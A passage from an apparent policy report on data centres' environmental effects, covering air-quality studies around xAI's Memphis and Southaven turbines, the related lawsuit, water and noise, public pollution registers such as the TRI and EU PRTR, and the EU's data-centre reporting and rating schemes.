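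The city hired a contractor and a laboratory to test the air at three places on 13 and 16 June 2025. It called the results "definitive and reassuring", according to the Memphis Flyer, but the tests were too limited to justify either description. The equipment could not detect nitrogen dioxide below about 20 parts per billion, or particles below 31 micrograms per cubic metre, which is more than three times the annual limit for fine particles. Its detection threshold for sulphur dioxide was above the federal hourly limit of 75 parts per billion. Ozone was not measured. The wind blew mostly from the south on both days, which would have carried the exhaust north rather than east to Boxtown. TIME also reported that the testers put their equipment under buildings, possibly against EPA guidance.

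Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis put the company's own emission figures into a dispersion model. Their paper, *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, reports that the turbines would raise fine-particle levels by about 1% in an area already above the national limit. Satellite data also showed no significant change in fine particles. The city's tests, which the researchers say agreed closely with their model, are only weak support for it. The laboratory detected no nitrogen dioxide or particles at any of the three places, so the tests would have agreed with any model that predicted levels below the detection thresholds.

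At TIME's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee analysed satellite data on nitrogen dioxide. Average levels rose by 3% after xAI arrived. Peak levels rose by 79% immediately around the site and by 9% in Boxtown. A peak is a single extreme reading, so it is noisy, and a nearby power station was also running more. The 3% rise is more reliable, but an average is a poor measure of short episodes, which can trigger asthma attacks.

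The groups measured different pollutants over different periods, so their results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Together, the results indicate that a large, lasting rise in fine particles near Colossus 1 is unlikely, but they do not establish how often nitrogen dioxide spiked.

### Southaven

The evidence is much stronger for Colossus 2, where xAI installed far more turbines. The first arrived in Southaven in August 2025. Capacity passed 1,000 MW in April 2026 and reached about 1,800 MW in July. The state listed 69 turbines that month, of which only 14 have selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

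Qiang and colleagues used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide from orbit every hour of daylight. For each scan, they took the average amount within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the amount in a similar area 10 to 20 km away. They compared this difference with the difference at the same hours and dates in 2024 and 2025. From April to July 2026, the difference had grown by about half of the earlier local average. The increase in August and September was 2.4 times larger than that. In data from a second satellite, the increase near the turbines was the most abnormal among 656 urban locations in the US.

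Several checks point to the turbines:

- The increase grew as xAI added turbines without SCR.
- It extended downwind and was strongest in light winds, which let pollution build up near its source.
- Two nearby power stations would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it.
- The same method found no increase around a large data centre campus under construction in Louisiana.

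About 116,000 people live in the area with the clearest increase. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee and 76% are Black. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitors that were recently active are 25 and 28 km away, outside the affected area. As of May, the one in Tennessee had reported no data for 2026.

Satellites measure the total number of molecules between the ground and the upper air, not the concentration people breathe. The health estimate is therefore based on an emission inventory, which uses each turbine's model and its running hours in June. The inventory puts emissions of nitrogen oxides at 216 kg an hour, or about 1,900 tonnes a year. This is plausible, because gas deliveries to the site later in the summer imply 181 to 309 kg an hour.

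With those emissions, the model estimates 4.4 premature deaths a year, valued at $49 million. A second model estimates 6.0, and a newer response rate raises the first figure to 8.5. All three estimates cover only particles that form from nitrogen oxides. They leave out ozone, asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide, and particles that turbines emit directly, so the true toll could well be higher.

People living near the site breathe the most nitrogen dioxide, but particles form over hours as the wind carries the exhaust away. Half of the estimated deaths occur more than about 150 km from the site, and 82% occur outside Mississippi, the state that allowed the turbines.

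Turbines without SCR emit 98% of the fleet's nitrogen oxides, and adding SCR to them would prevent about 88% of the deaths. Qiang and colleagues also show why a regulator might not require it. On a new turbine, the health benefits over 30 years are about 1.5 times the cost, but over a single year at one site they are 0.18 times the cost. If Mississippi counts only the benefits to its own residents, they are less than 0.3 times the cost even over 30 years. A turbine that moves every year or two could therefore fail a cost-benefit test at every site and never be fitted with SCR.

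| Air study | Main finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| City of Memphis, 2025 | No dangerous levels | High detection thresholds, two days, no ozone |
| Batbaatar and colleagues | Fine particles up about 1% | The model relied on the company's emission figures |
| University of Tennessee, for TIME | Nitrogen dioxide up 3% on average, peaks up 79% | Could not separate xAI from a nearby power station |
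| Qiang and colleagues | Nitrogen dioxide up by about half near Southaven | Does not measure the air at ground level |

At full output, the original Memphis turbines would have emitted roughly 125 to 205 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. Qiang and colleagues estimate that their method's detection threshold for Southaven is about 100 kg an hour. If the Memphis turbines often ran at half load, even this better method might have missed their emissions.

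### The lawsuit and the position now

The NAACP's lawsuit asks the court to order pollution controls and impose civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to Stan. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as one violation, the penalties could reach $3.4 million a day. xAI argues that it relied on the state regulator's advice.

The US Justice Department took xAI's side in June. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the department argued shutting off the power for Colossus 2 would threaten national security, and that a Pentagon official told the court Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to let the department end the case. The department has since filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that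 the department can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October, Brown let the case go ahead and rejected xAI's argument that citizens' lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. She has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

xAI agreed with the state in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It had shut off 11 by the end of August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). Under the amended agreement, permission for the turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) expires at the end of 2026, while most of the others may stay until dates between March and July 2027. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the turbines still allowed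 in January will emit about 16% more per unit of capacity than those allowed in December. The state could avoid this at no cost by requiring xAI to remove the cleanest turbines last.

A permanent plant of 41 turbines is under construction at the same site. Its permit requires SCR and continuous measurement of nitrogen oxides, and caps nitrogen oxide emissions at about a fifth of the temporary fleet's estimated level. The NAACP cites a study estimating the plant's health damage at $30–44 million a year. At Qiang and colleagues' cost per tonne, the permitted nitrogen oxides would account for only about $10 million of that. Most of the rest would have to come from directly emitted particles or from differences between the models. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Elon Musk expected one new xAI site to open by the end of November and another in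 December.

### Water and noise

There is less evidence about water, and much of it concerns how much a site uses rather than how that use affects others. In The Dalles, Oregon, city records showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, but that figure does not show that anyone's tap or well ran low.

Beverly Morris's complaint about Meta's data centre in Georgia is still an allegation. To test it, a hydrologist would need water levels in her well and others nearby from before construction, the dates and rates of any pumping at the site, and rainfall over the same period. If the levels fell when pumping or digging began, and fell more in wells closer to the site, the case against the data centre would be strong.

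In Memphis, residents feared that xAI would draw on the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. The company began work on an $80 million plant that would clean sewage water for use in cooling instead. Sarah Houston, who runs the local group Protect Our Aquifer, told TIME it was a "huge step in the right direction", but asked who would operate the plant if xAI left.

Yearly totals may not show a site's peak demand on a water system. A site that uses 300 million litres a year averages about 0.8 million litres a day. If it evaporates most of that on hot days, it might need three or four times as much on the hottest afternoons, when gardens and farms also need the most. The utility has to size its pipes and pumps for that peak.

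Noise is easier to measure, and neighbours notice it immediately. Gaffney describes a constant drone in the homes near the Southaven turbines, like a plane that takes off and never leaves, despite a $7 million sound wall. One family's children say it keeps them awake. Residents have brought a proposed class action over the noise, claiming it lowers their homes' value (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). A reporter's visit is good evidence that the noise exists, but proving how far it exceeds a legal limit would require hourly decibel readings at the property line, especially at night, and readings from before the turbines arrived.

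### What an independent assessor would need

Most of the uncertainty in these cases comes from a short list of figures that operators already have or could easily collect.

| Figure | What it would settle | What the public can see today |
|---|---|---|
| Running hours of each generator and turbine | Actual emissions, as opposed to permitted ones | Usually only the permit limit. A copy of the Southaven hours for June 2026 is online |
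| Stack tests | Emissions per megawatt-hour | Some, in permit files. Qiang and colleagues used tests from other sites to check their Southaven figures |
| Hourly emissions | Short peaks that may trigger asthma | Large power stations report them to the EPA. The temporary Southaven turbines do not |
| Hourly electricity load | Which power stations supplied the site, and so who breathed the pollution | Almost never. Some companies publish a yearly total for each site |
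| Water use on the peak day | Strain on pipes and wells | Rarely. Permits may give the maximum allowed |
| Source of the water | Which aquifer, river or utility bears the demand | Often, in water permits |

Disclosure rules should start with generators' running hours. US rules already require an hour meter on most emergency diesel engines, so publishing the readings would cost little. The readings matter most where a permit sets no firm limit. Harress describes a draft permit for a data centre in Rankin County, Mississippi, that would allow each of 50 diesel generators 100 hours of maintenance a year and unlimited hours in emergencies. At full load and 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, the maintenance alone would emit 90 tonnes a year. Ten days of emergency running would add more than 200 tonnes, possibly without anyone outside the company and the regulator knowing.

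Operators have a better reason to resist publishing hourly load, because competitors could use it to see when a site starts and finishes a large training run. An assessor could use the hourly figures confidentially and publish only the health estimate. One number a year would be enough for peak water use.

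## What public pollution registers for other industries have achieved

For decades, factories, mines and power stations have had to report their yearly pollution to public registers, official databases where anyone can look up what a named site releases. Research on these registers is the best available guide to what a similar register could achieve for data centres.

### The American register

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious leak the next year. In 1986 the US Congress passed a right-to-know law that created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). According to the EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*, the TRI now covers 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories. Companies have to publish what they release, but the TRI doesn't limit the amount. The EPA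 expects the publicity to push them to release less.

A site must report if it belongs to a listed industry, has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees, and handles enough of a listed chemical, according to Ecesis' *TRI Reporting*, a software vendor's guide. The threshold is usually 25,000 pounds (11 tonnes) a year for a chemical the site makes or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in some other way. Thresholds are much lower for toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things, down to 0.1 grams for dioxins.

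For each chemical, the site reports how much it released to air, water and land, and how much it recycled, treated or burned for energy. Forms for the previous year are due on 1 July, and preliminary figures for each site go online in mid-July, according to the EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*.

A company can keep a chemical's exact name secret if it files a justification, which the EPA can reject and any citizen can challenge. It must still publish a generic name and report the quantity. Fines can reach about $70,000 a day for each violation.

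### The European register

The EU has had a similar register since the 2000s. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1244* (2024) replaces it from the 2027 reporting year and implements a protocol to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information. A site must report if it carries out a listed activity, such as burning fuel in a plant of at least 20 MW of heat, and exceeds a yearly threshold for a pollutant or for waste. The thresholds include 100 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, 100 kg of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs, common refrigerants) and 2 tonnes of hazardous waste sent off-site.

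These sites must also report their energy use, water use, production volume and operating hours. They have to measure their releases where measuring is practicable, calculate them where it is not, and estimate only as a last resort. They must state which method they used, and national authorities assess the quality of the figures.

A country that withholds any data must list what is missing for each installation and explain why. Under a 2003 EU directive, countries can't withhold emissions data on grounds of commercial secrecy, but they can sometimes withhold data on production volume or energy use for that reason.

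| | US register | EU register from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Listed industries | Listed activities above a set size |
| Energy and water use | No | Yes |
| How sites obtain figures | Any reasonable estimate | Measurement first, estimates last |
| What can stay secret | A chemical's exact name | Some business data, with reasons for each site |
| Fines | Up to about $70,000 a day per violation | Compulsory, but each country sets the amount |
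| First publication | Mid-July of the next year | Within about 12 months |

### How investors and neighbours reacted

The EPA released the first TRI figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, looked for abnormal returns that day, meaning changes in share price beyond what the market's overall movement would predict. Companies in the TRI lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

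*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut emissions more than others in their industry. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found that German share prices also fell when the EU published its first register, although Germany already had strict environmental rules.

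The early American studies may have overstated how certain their results were. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that they treated each company's share price as an independent test, although all the companies' figures came out on the same day. Any other news that day could have moved many of the shares together. With 100 companies, even a small correlation of 0.05 between their abnormal returns makes the margin of error about 2.4 times as large as the standard formula gives. When Bui corrected for this among oil companies, the share price effect was no longer significant. This makes Hamilton's $4.1 million figure much less certain, though it does not disprove his result for other industries.

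Evidence from house prices is also mixed. Bui and a co-author found in 2002 that TRI figures had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts. The EPA then provided a better test by adding several heavily polluting industries to the TRI, because the plants already existed and only the information was new. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland explain that these industries had to start reporting in 1998 and the public first saw their figures in 2000. Sanders found that the additional data changed what households believed about local pollution.

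### Why reported releases fell

Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective environmental tools. But publicity is only one possible explanation for the fall. Companies may have been responding to other regulations, switching to chemicals that were not on the list, sending waste elsewhere or changing how they calculated their figures.

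Bui tested several of these explanations on oil refineries by matching their TRI reports to confidential census data on what each refinery bought and sold. The refineries' toxic releases to air fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1995. Lower production does not explain the fall, because output grew from 14.6 to 16.0 million barrels a day between 1987 and 1995. Refineries also used more of the listed chemicals benzene, toluene, xylene and sulphuric acid in 1992 than in 1987, yet reported releasing less of them.

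The best explanation was ordinary regulation of other air pollutants, such as nitrogen oxides and particles. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals. Toxic releases to water, where the rules on other pollutants were much looser, rose by almost 54%, though from a far lower level.

Publicity may still have helped indirectly. Refineries in states with numerical targets for TRI chemicals released significantly less for their size, and Bui thinks this was most likely because state and local governments used the data to write stricter rules. This evidence is weaker because Bui classified the states by the laws they had in 1999, after the period in question, so some states may have adopted their targets after the cuts.

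Refineries also can't easily switch chemicals, because crude oil makes up over 90% of their inputs. Other industries have more ways to improve their figures without polluting less. Bui cites a 1998 study by Khanna and colleagues in which chemical companies responded to the stock market's reaction partly by sending more waste off-site. The TRI's chemical list doubled to more than 600 by 1995, so totals from different years are comparable only for chemicals on the list throughout.

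### Checking the reports against other evidence

All these studies rely on companies' self-reported figures. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that large reported falls were "not always matched" by similar falls at the monitors. The 45% fall is therefore probably not a reliable measure of how much cleaner the air became. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from sites that don't report, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a company lied.

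Companies can also over-report their emissions. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, whose reported chromium emissions rose from 164 pounds in 2015 to 5,556 in 2017. The figure rose because Boeing had started counting all the chromium materials it bought, without subtracting what stayed on the aircraft or in its filters. Had the 2017 figure been correct, the area would have been one of the worst places in the country for cancer-causing air. EPA staff had noticed the figures and asked Boeing about them, and Boeing said they were accurate. Oregon's state regulator had much lower and more accurate figures because it makes companies submit their calculations and then checks them.

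ProPublica then contacted the 200 sites that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 companies that replied, 29% found errors in what they had reported. The error rate for the whole register is probably lower, since choosing the sites with the highest figures tends to pick out those that reported too much. The 29% is also a poor guide to how many companies report too little, because those companies have less reason to correct themselves.

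The EPA does not generally require companies to measure what leaves their chimneys. Many instead estimate emissions by multiplying their production by an emission factor, an average that may be decades old. The agency runs desk checks for sudden changes, repeated figures and conflicts with other programmes, according to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality*. But its fines are almost always for failing to report, according to ProPublica. The EPA has also made mistakes itself, and in 2019 its inspector general warned that public TRI data on releases from sewage treatment works were inaccurate (alert reproduced by infoDOCKET, 2019).

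### Whether data centres have to report

Data centres are not among the TRI's listed industries, and the EPA's *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities* includes no rule that would add them. Power stations are listed only if they burn coal or oil, so xAI's gas turbines at Southaven are also outside the TRI. A data centre owned by a federal agency must report regardless of its industry, but only if it handles enough of a listed chemical.

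Adding the industry would not be enough, because the TRI leaves out the pollutants that matter most near these sites.

| Source at a data centre | On the US chemical list? | EU threshold per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides from generators and turbines | No | 100 tonnes released |
| Ammonia used to clean turbine exhaust | Yes | 10 tonnes released |
| HFC refrigerants in chillers | No | 100 kg released |
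| Ethylene glycol, an antifreeze in some cooling systems | Yes | Not listed |

Some of the largest sites could still have to report to the TRI because of the ammonia they use. Selective catalytic reduction uses roughly one molecule of ammonia for each molecule of nitrogen oxides it removes. Cutting Southaven's estimated 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year by 90% would therefore take about 630 tonnes of ammonia, well over 100 times the TRI threshold. The EPA can also order individual sites to report regardless of industry, as it did with 29 that handled ethylene oxide, a carcinogen.

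Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) counts 10,500 diesel generators at data centres in northern Virginia, with a combined capacity of nearly 27 gigawatts. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) has no figures for these generators, so residents depend on permit files. Under an EPA proposal, they might not learn about a data centre until its permits are approved (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

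The EU register covers more. A European site with Southaven's emissions would exceed the 100-tonne threshold for nitrogen oxides 19 times over, and would have to publish its emissions and operating hours every year. Backup generators are less likely to reach that threshold. The engines at a site with 100 MW of computing equipment are large enough to be covered if the authority adds their capacities together, but at 6 grams per kilowatt-hour they would have to run at full load for about 128 hours to emit 100 tonnes, and in most years they run far less. The site could still have to report because of its hazardous waste, since replacing a room of lead-acid batteries can easily produce more than the 2-tonne threshold.

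Even then, it is unclear how much the site would have to report. The law covers the listed activity, here burning fuel, plus "directly associated" activities on the same site that have a technical connection to it. On a narrow reading, the operator reports only the generators' fuel and hours, while a broad reading adds the electricity and water that the computer halls use. The Commission has to publish guidance on these definitions, and one worked example for a data centre would settle which reading applies. The EU also has a separate database for data centres, with different rules.

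Another EU proposal would reduce checks on the generators themselves. Backup generators are exempt from emission limits, but operators must measure their exhaust periodically. The European Commission's *Environment Omnibus Package* (2026) would require measurements on newer, cleaner units of at least 20 MW every 1,500 operating hours instead of every 500, and at least every five years. Most units would reach the five-year limit first, since an engine that runs 50 hours a year takes ten years to reach 500 hours. The change would mainly affect engines that run more than 100 hours a year, the ones that most need checking.

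### Designing a register for data centres

The evidence most clearly supports naming each site. Journalists, home buyers and state regulators can act only on figures they can tie to a particular place. California's AB 1577 would lose this advantage because its totals are anonymous.

Publicity alone may have less effect on data centres than on chemical plants. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that sites improved faster after disclosure if they were smaller, closer to headquarters and privately owned. They suggest in *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?*, published in The Regulatory Review, that isolated sites and large rural ones may need other incentives. Many AI campuses are large and rural. If Bui is right about the refineries, a register will achieve most where a regulator uses it to set limits.

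Accurate figures should be easier to obtain for data centres than for chemical plants, which often have to estimate their leaks. Utilities already meter most of a data centre's electricity and water, so a regulator can compare the operator's report with the utility's bills. For other figures, the regulator can use a mass balance, which the National Academies describe as a way to check release estimates by comparing what enters a site with what leaves it. If an operator buys 300 kg of refrigerant to top up its chillers, about 300 kg has probably leaked. The regulator can similarly check generators' running hours against fuel deliveries. The law should fix these methods in advance so that a company can't lower its figures by changing the calculation.

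A regulator could also check a much larger share of data centres than the EPA checks of factories. Bui reports that the EPA's quality surveys covered about 50 plants, while the TRI has more than 21,000. At that rate, the EPA would check the average plant about once every 400 years. Far fewer than 21,000 data centres are large enough to train advanced AI models, so inspectors could audit each of them every few years. Fines should apply to wrong figures as well as missing ones. The register should also keep old versions visible, because companies can revise TRI reports at any time. ProPublica notes that several lowered their ethylene oxide figures after the EPA found the chemical to be about 30 times more dangerous than it had thought.

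De Marchi and Hamilton used a simple statistical check that could help auditors decide where to look. It compares the first digits of reported figures with Benford's law, a pattern found in many sets of naturally varying figures, in which about 30% start with a 1 and only 5% with a 9. People who invent or round numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. The test works only on large sets of figures, so it suits monthly data from many sites better than one company's yearly total.

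Exemptions need tight limits because they tend to grow. In 2006 the EPA allowed more sites to use a short TRI form that leaves out quantities, and Congress had to pass a law in 2009 to reverse the change. Lists of industries and chemicals also go out of date. Power stations and metal mines did not have to report during the TRI's first decade. New cooling chemicals could also go unreported, although few seem to be on the way. By February 2026 the EPA had accepted only one chemical for a fast-track review it offers to data centre suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Offer to Prioritize Data Center Chemicals Finds Few Takers* (2026). A threshold in megawatts of IT load would stay useful longer than an industry list because it would cover any large site, however its owner classifies the business.

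## What data centre operators must report each year

Since 2024, the EU has required anyone who operates a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures on its energy, water and equipment to a European database each year. That is enough power for only about 400 H100s, so any site that could train an advanced model is far above the threshold. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for a fossil-free internet, thinks the results are probably the most complete public data on the industry, though with significant gaps.

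### What the EU scheme asks for

The rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). Reports are due by 15 May and cover the previous calendar year. The operator first gives the site's name, municipality, owner, operator, type and opening date, and how much spare power and cooling equipment it has. It then fills in 24 indicators, which cover:

- the power rating of the installed computing equipment, and the floor area
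- total energy use, the computing equipment's share of it, and the energy from backup generators
- renewable energy, split into on-site generation, purchase contracts and certificates
- water intake, with drinking water listed separately
- refrigerant types, temperatures, local weather and any waste heat that others reuse
- batteries and other services to the grid
- server capacity, storage capacity and data traffic

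The Commission uses these figures to calculate four ratios. The first two are the share of a site's energy that is renewable and the share that is reused as heat. The third, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The fourth, water usage effectiveness (WUE), is the site's water intake divided by the energy its computing equipment uses.

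Both ratios depend on where the meters are. Most operators measure computing energy at the uninterruptible power supply, the batteries that take over during a power cut, so losses in the wiring beyond that point count as computing energy. Water intake includes water that the site later discharges, but not the water that power stations use to generate the site's electricity.

The power rating also has a loophole. Operators should add up the ratings of their installed equipment, but if they can't, they may report the load the building could support. For a half-empty building, this could double the reported figure.

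The reporting form has no field for a data centre's customers. If the Abilene campus were in Europe, its report would name the owner and the operator, but not OpenAI, which uses the chips.

The Commission publishes only national and EU-wide totals and averages, on an online dashboard. A confidentiality clause covers the figures for individual sites. The EU directive behind the scheme also requires operators to publish some information themselves, unless it is a trade secret.

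### How many sites reported

The first reporting round covered 2023. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, counts 770 reporting data centres, 35% of an estimated 2,199. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* gives the share as 36%.

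Neither figure is an exact compliance rate. The estimate of 2,199 relied partly on a directory in which operators list themselves voluntarily, and nobody knows how many of those sites are above 500 kilowatts. Only 608 of the 770 sites that reported were above that level. The smaller ones reported because Germany requires it from 300 kilowatts, or because they volunteered.

Coverage looks worse when measured by electricity. The country totals in the study add up to 14.1 terawatt-hours, while EU data centres used 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026). The figures cover different years, but the reporting sites probably account for only about a fifth of the industry's consumption. If both estimates are roughly right, the average non-reporting site uses about twice as much electricity as the average reporting site.

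Participation varied widely between countries. About 73% of Germany's estimated data centres reported, but only 15% of Ireland's and 7% of Sweden's. Six countries provided no usable data.

The study gives several reasons. Some national systems were late. Colocation operators, who rent out space for other companies' servers, often can't see their customers' figures. The portal was also hard to use, and 75% of 71 workshop participants rated the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult. Some countries have penalties for not reporting, but the Green Web Foundation knows of no operator that has faced any consequences.

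These problems explain only part of the gap, because operators can produce such figures when they want to. Signatories of the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, a voluntary industry scheme, represent 90% of Europe's data centre capacity, and 95% of them met its obligations in the first reporting period.

No country could supply a full count of its data centres, which is a more basic problem because authorities can't chase operators they don't know about. An inspector checking compliance with an AI treaty would have the same difficulty with undeclared facilities, whose owners might also be hiding them on purpose.

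It is unclear whether participation has improved since the first round. Mereu quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that only half of the 770 data centres required to report did so in 2026. But 770 is the number that reported in the first round, not the number required to report. The official may have meant that reports fell to about 385, or someone may have confused the two figures.

### How reliable the figures are

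The European Commission's study concludes that around 80% of the reported data is accurate and reliable. That estimate is too generous, because the study's tests only caught values that were impossible or unlikely. The tests treated any PUE between 1.05 and 2.5 as plausible, so they would not have flagged a site that reported 1.2 when its true PUE was 1.5.

Some of the tests were very easy to pass. One required a site's yearly energy use in kilowatt-hours to at least equal its power rating in kilowatts, which is the energy it would use in one hour at full power. Nearly 3% of sites failed, perhaps because they entered megawatt-hours by mistake.

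The figures for backup generators are especially doubtful. More than a fifth of sites gave no valid figure. The average was about 193,000 kilowatt-hours, or 1% of a site's energy, equivalent to running the whole site on its generators for 85 hours a year. The study team's interviews suggested that this was far from reality. Europe therefore collects information that health researchers in the US lack, but can't yet rely on it.

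As a further check, the last column shows the average load on each country's computing equipment. Dividing the country's total energy by its average PUE gives the energy the equipment used. Dividing that by the energy the equipment would use at full power all year gives its average load.

| Country | Sites | IT power (MW) | Energy (GWh) | Average PUE | Average WUE | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
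| Belgium | 16 | 236 | 1,071 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 45% |
| Finland | 25 | 220 | 1,091 | 1.17 | 0.07 | 48% |
| France | 133 | 1,311 | 2,417 | 1.55 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Germany | 335 | 947 | 4,609 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Ireland | 18 | 316 | 1,412 | 1.18 | 0.64 | 43% |
| All reporting sites | 770 | 3,739 | 14,088 | 1.36 | 0.58 | 32% |

Based on the reported figures, French data centres run at a third of the load of data centres elsewhere. This is unlikely, so some of them probably overstated their power, either through a unit error or by reporting what their buildings could support. At Germany's average load, the French sites would need only about 445 MW, and the EU total would fall from 3.7 GW to 2.9 GW. Even the higher total is only three times the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

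The study also gives an average of 17 MW per site, against a median of 1.3 MW. Multiplying 17 MW by the 698 sites that disclosed their power gives about 12 GW, more than three times the sum of the country totals. One calculation must have included a few absurd entries that the other excluded. The Dutch water figures are similarly inconsistent, with sites reporting 1.36 million cubic metres, about five times what their average WUE implies.

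In four countries, only one site reported, so the published totals are that site's own figures. Malta's site used 7.95 gigawatt-hours, with 0.64 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.40. Dividing the total by the PUE gives about 5.7 gigawatt-hours for computing, slightly more than 0.64 MW of equipment could use by running all year without a pause. The error may be small, but an outsider can find it only because the figures belong to one site, and a much larger error could go unnoticed in a total for 335 German sites.

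The PUE results are probably the most useful. The EU average of 1.36 is weighted by energy use. Sites above 10 MW averaged 1.21, and those between 0.5 and 1 MW averaged 1.64. Large sites tend to be newer and more professionally managed, so most AI compute facilities would have good PUE scores regardless of their effect on the surrounding area.

### How a site with an excellent PUE can still strain the water supply

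Belgium had the best average PUE in the EU and the worst average WUE. One very large site probably explains both. Only one Belgian site reported more than 10 MW, and the size classes of the others imply that it has at least 175 MW.

The two results often go together because evaporating water is an efficient way to remove heat. Suppose a developer can choose between two ways of cooling the 100 MW site from the earlier example, whose computing equipment uses about 610 million kilowatt-hours a year. The first column uses Belgium's averages, and the second uses plausible values for dry coolers.

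| | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| WUE (litres per kilowatt-hour) | 1.28 | 0.05 |
| Electricity for cooling and other overhead | 92 million kWh | 214 million kWh |
| Water intake | 781 million litres | 31 million litres |

Evaporative cooling saves the site 122 million kilowatt-hours a year but requires an extra 750 million litres of water. The site's total intake equals the household use of about 18,000 people, at 120 litres a day each. If it shares its wells with a town of 20,000, it will nearly double the demand on them. On the hottest days, the site might need three or four times its daily average, or 6 to 9 million litres.

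WUE doesn't reflect the source of the water or its local scarcity, so a site that takes treated sewage or water from a large river could do little harm with the same WUE as one that takes scarce local water. Dry cooling also burdens other people, because power stations have to generate the additional electricity it uses.

A good WUE also does not guarantee a small effect, because it is a ratio. A 1,000 MW campus with an excellent WUE of 0.1 would take in about 610 million litres a year, the same as a 100 MW site with a WUE of 1.0. A water company can do little with the ratio alone, because it needs to know the volume, the source and the peak demand.

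### Grades from A to G

The EU plans to give each data centre a label like those on fridges. The legal basis is the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which the European Commission put forward on 21 September. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to scrutinise the regulation before it could enter into force.

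CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* describes grades for energy and water efficiency. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, gives the limits for the top and bottom grades. A site would get an A for energy with a PUE of 1.15 or less and a G with a PUE above 1.90. It would get an A for water with a WUE of 0.10 or less and a G with a WUE above 1.00. Belgium's averages would earn an A for energy and a G for water.

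The database would generate the labels automatically from operators' reports. The July draft required the first labels by 15 August 2027 and made them public and valid for one year. Residents could look up a named site, which would be an improvement on national averages. Data centres for defence and civil protection would be exempt. Developers could also choose to get a label at the design stage, which would give the public a forecast to compare with the site's later grades.

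The most serious criticism is that the grades ignore how efficiently the computing equipment works. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) made this point about an earlier draft. PUE counts every kilowatt-hour that reaches a server as useful, even if the server is idle. Suppose a site uses 100 million kilowatt-hours for computing and 20 million for everything else, giving a PUE of 1.20. The operator then switches off its idle servers, which cuts computing to 70 million but overhead only to 18 million, because some of it is fixed. The site now uses 27% less electricity, yet its PUE has risen to 1.26. Under the limits in the March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), its grade would drop from B to C.

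The Commission could add indicators for computing equipment later. Linklaters notes that these indicators are among the options for a review due by the end of 2028. They are hard to design because a fair measure of useful work would have to cover video streaming, bank records and model training.

*EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) makes a different objection on behalf of a technology trade association. Hot places do need more cooling, and dry places have more reason to save water even if that uses more electricity. But the first round of data suggests that climate is not the main reason for differences in PUE. Among sites of 2 to 10 MW, the average was 1.38 in Italy and 1.86 in Belgium. The label could show the local climate and water stress next to the grades without changing the scale.

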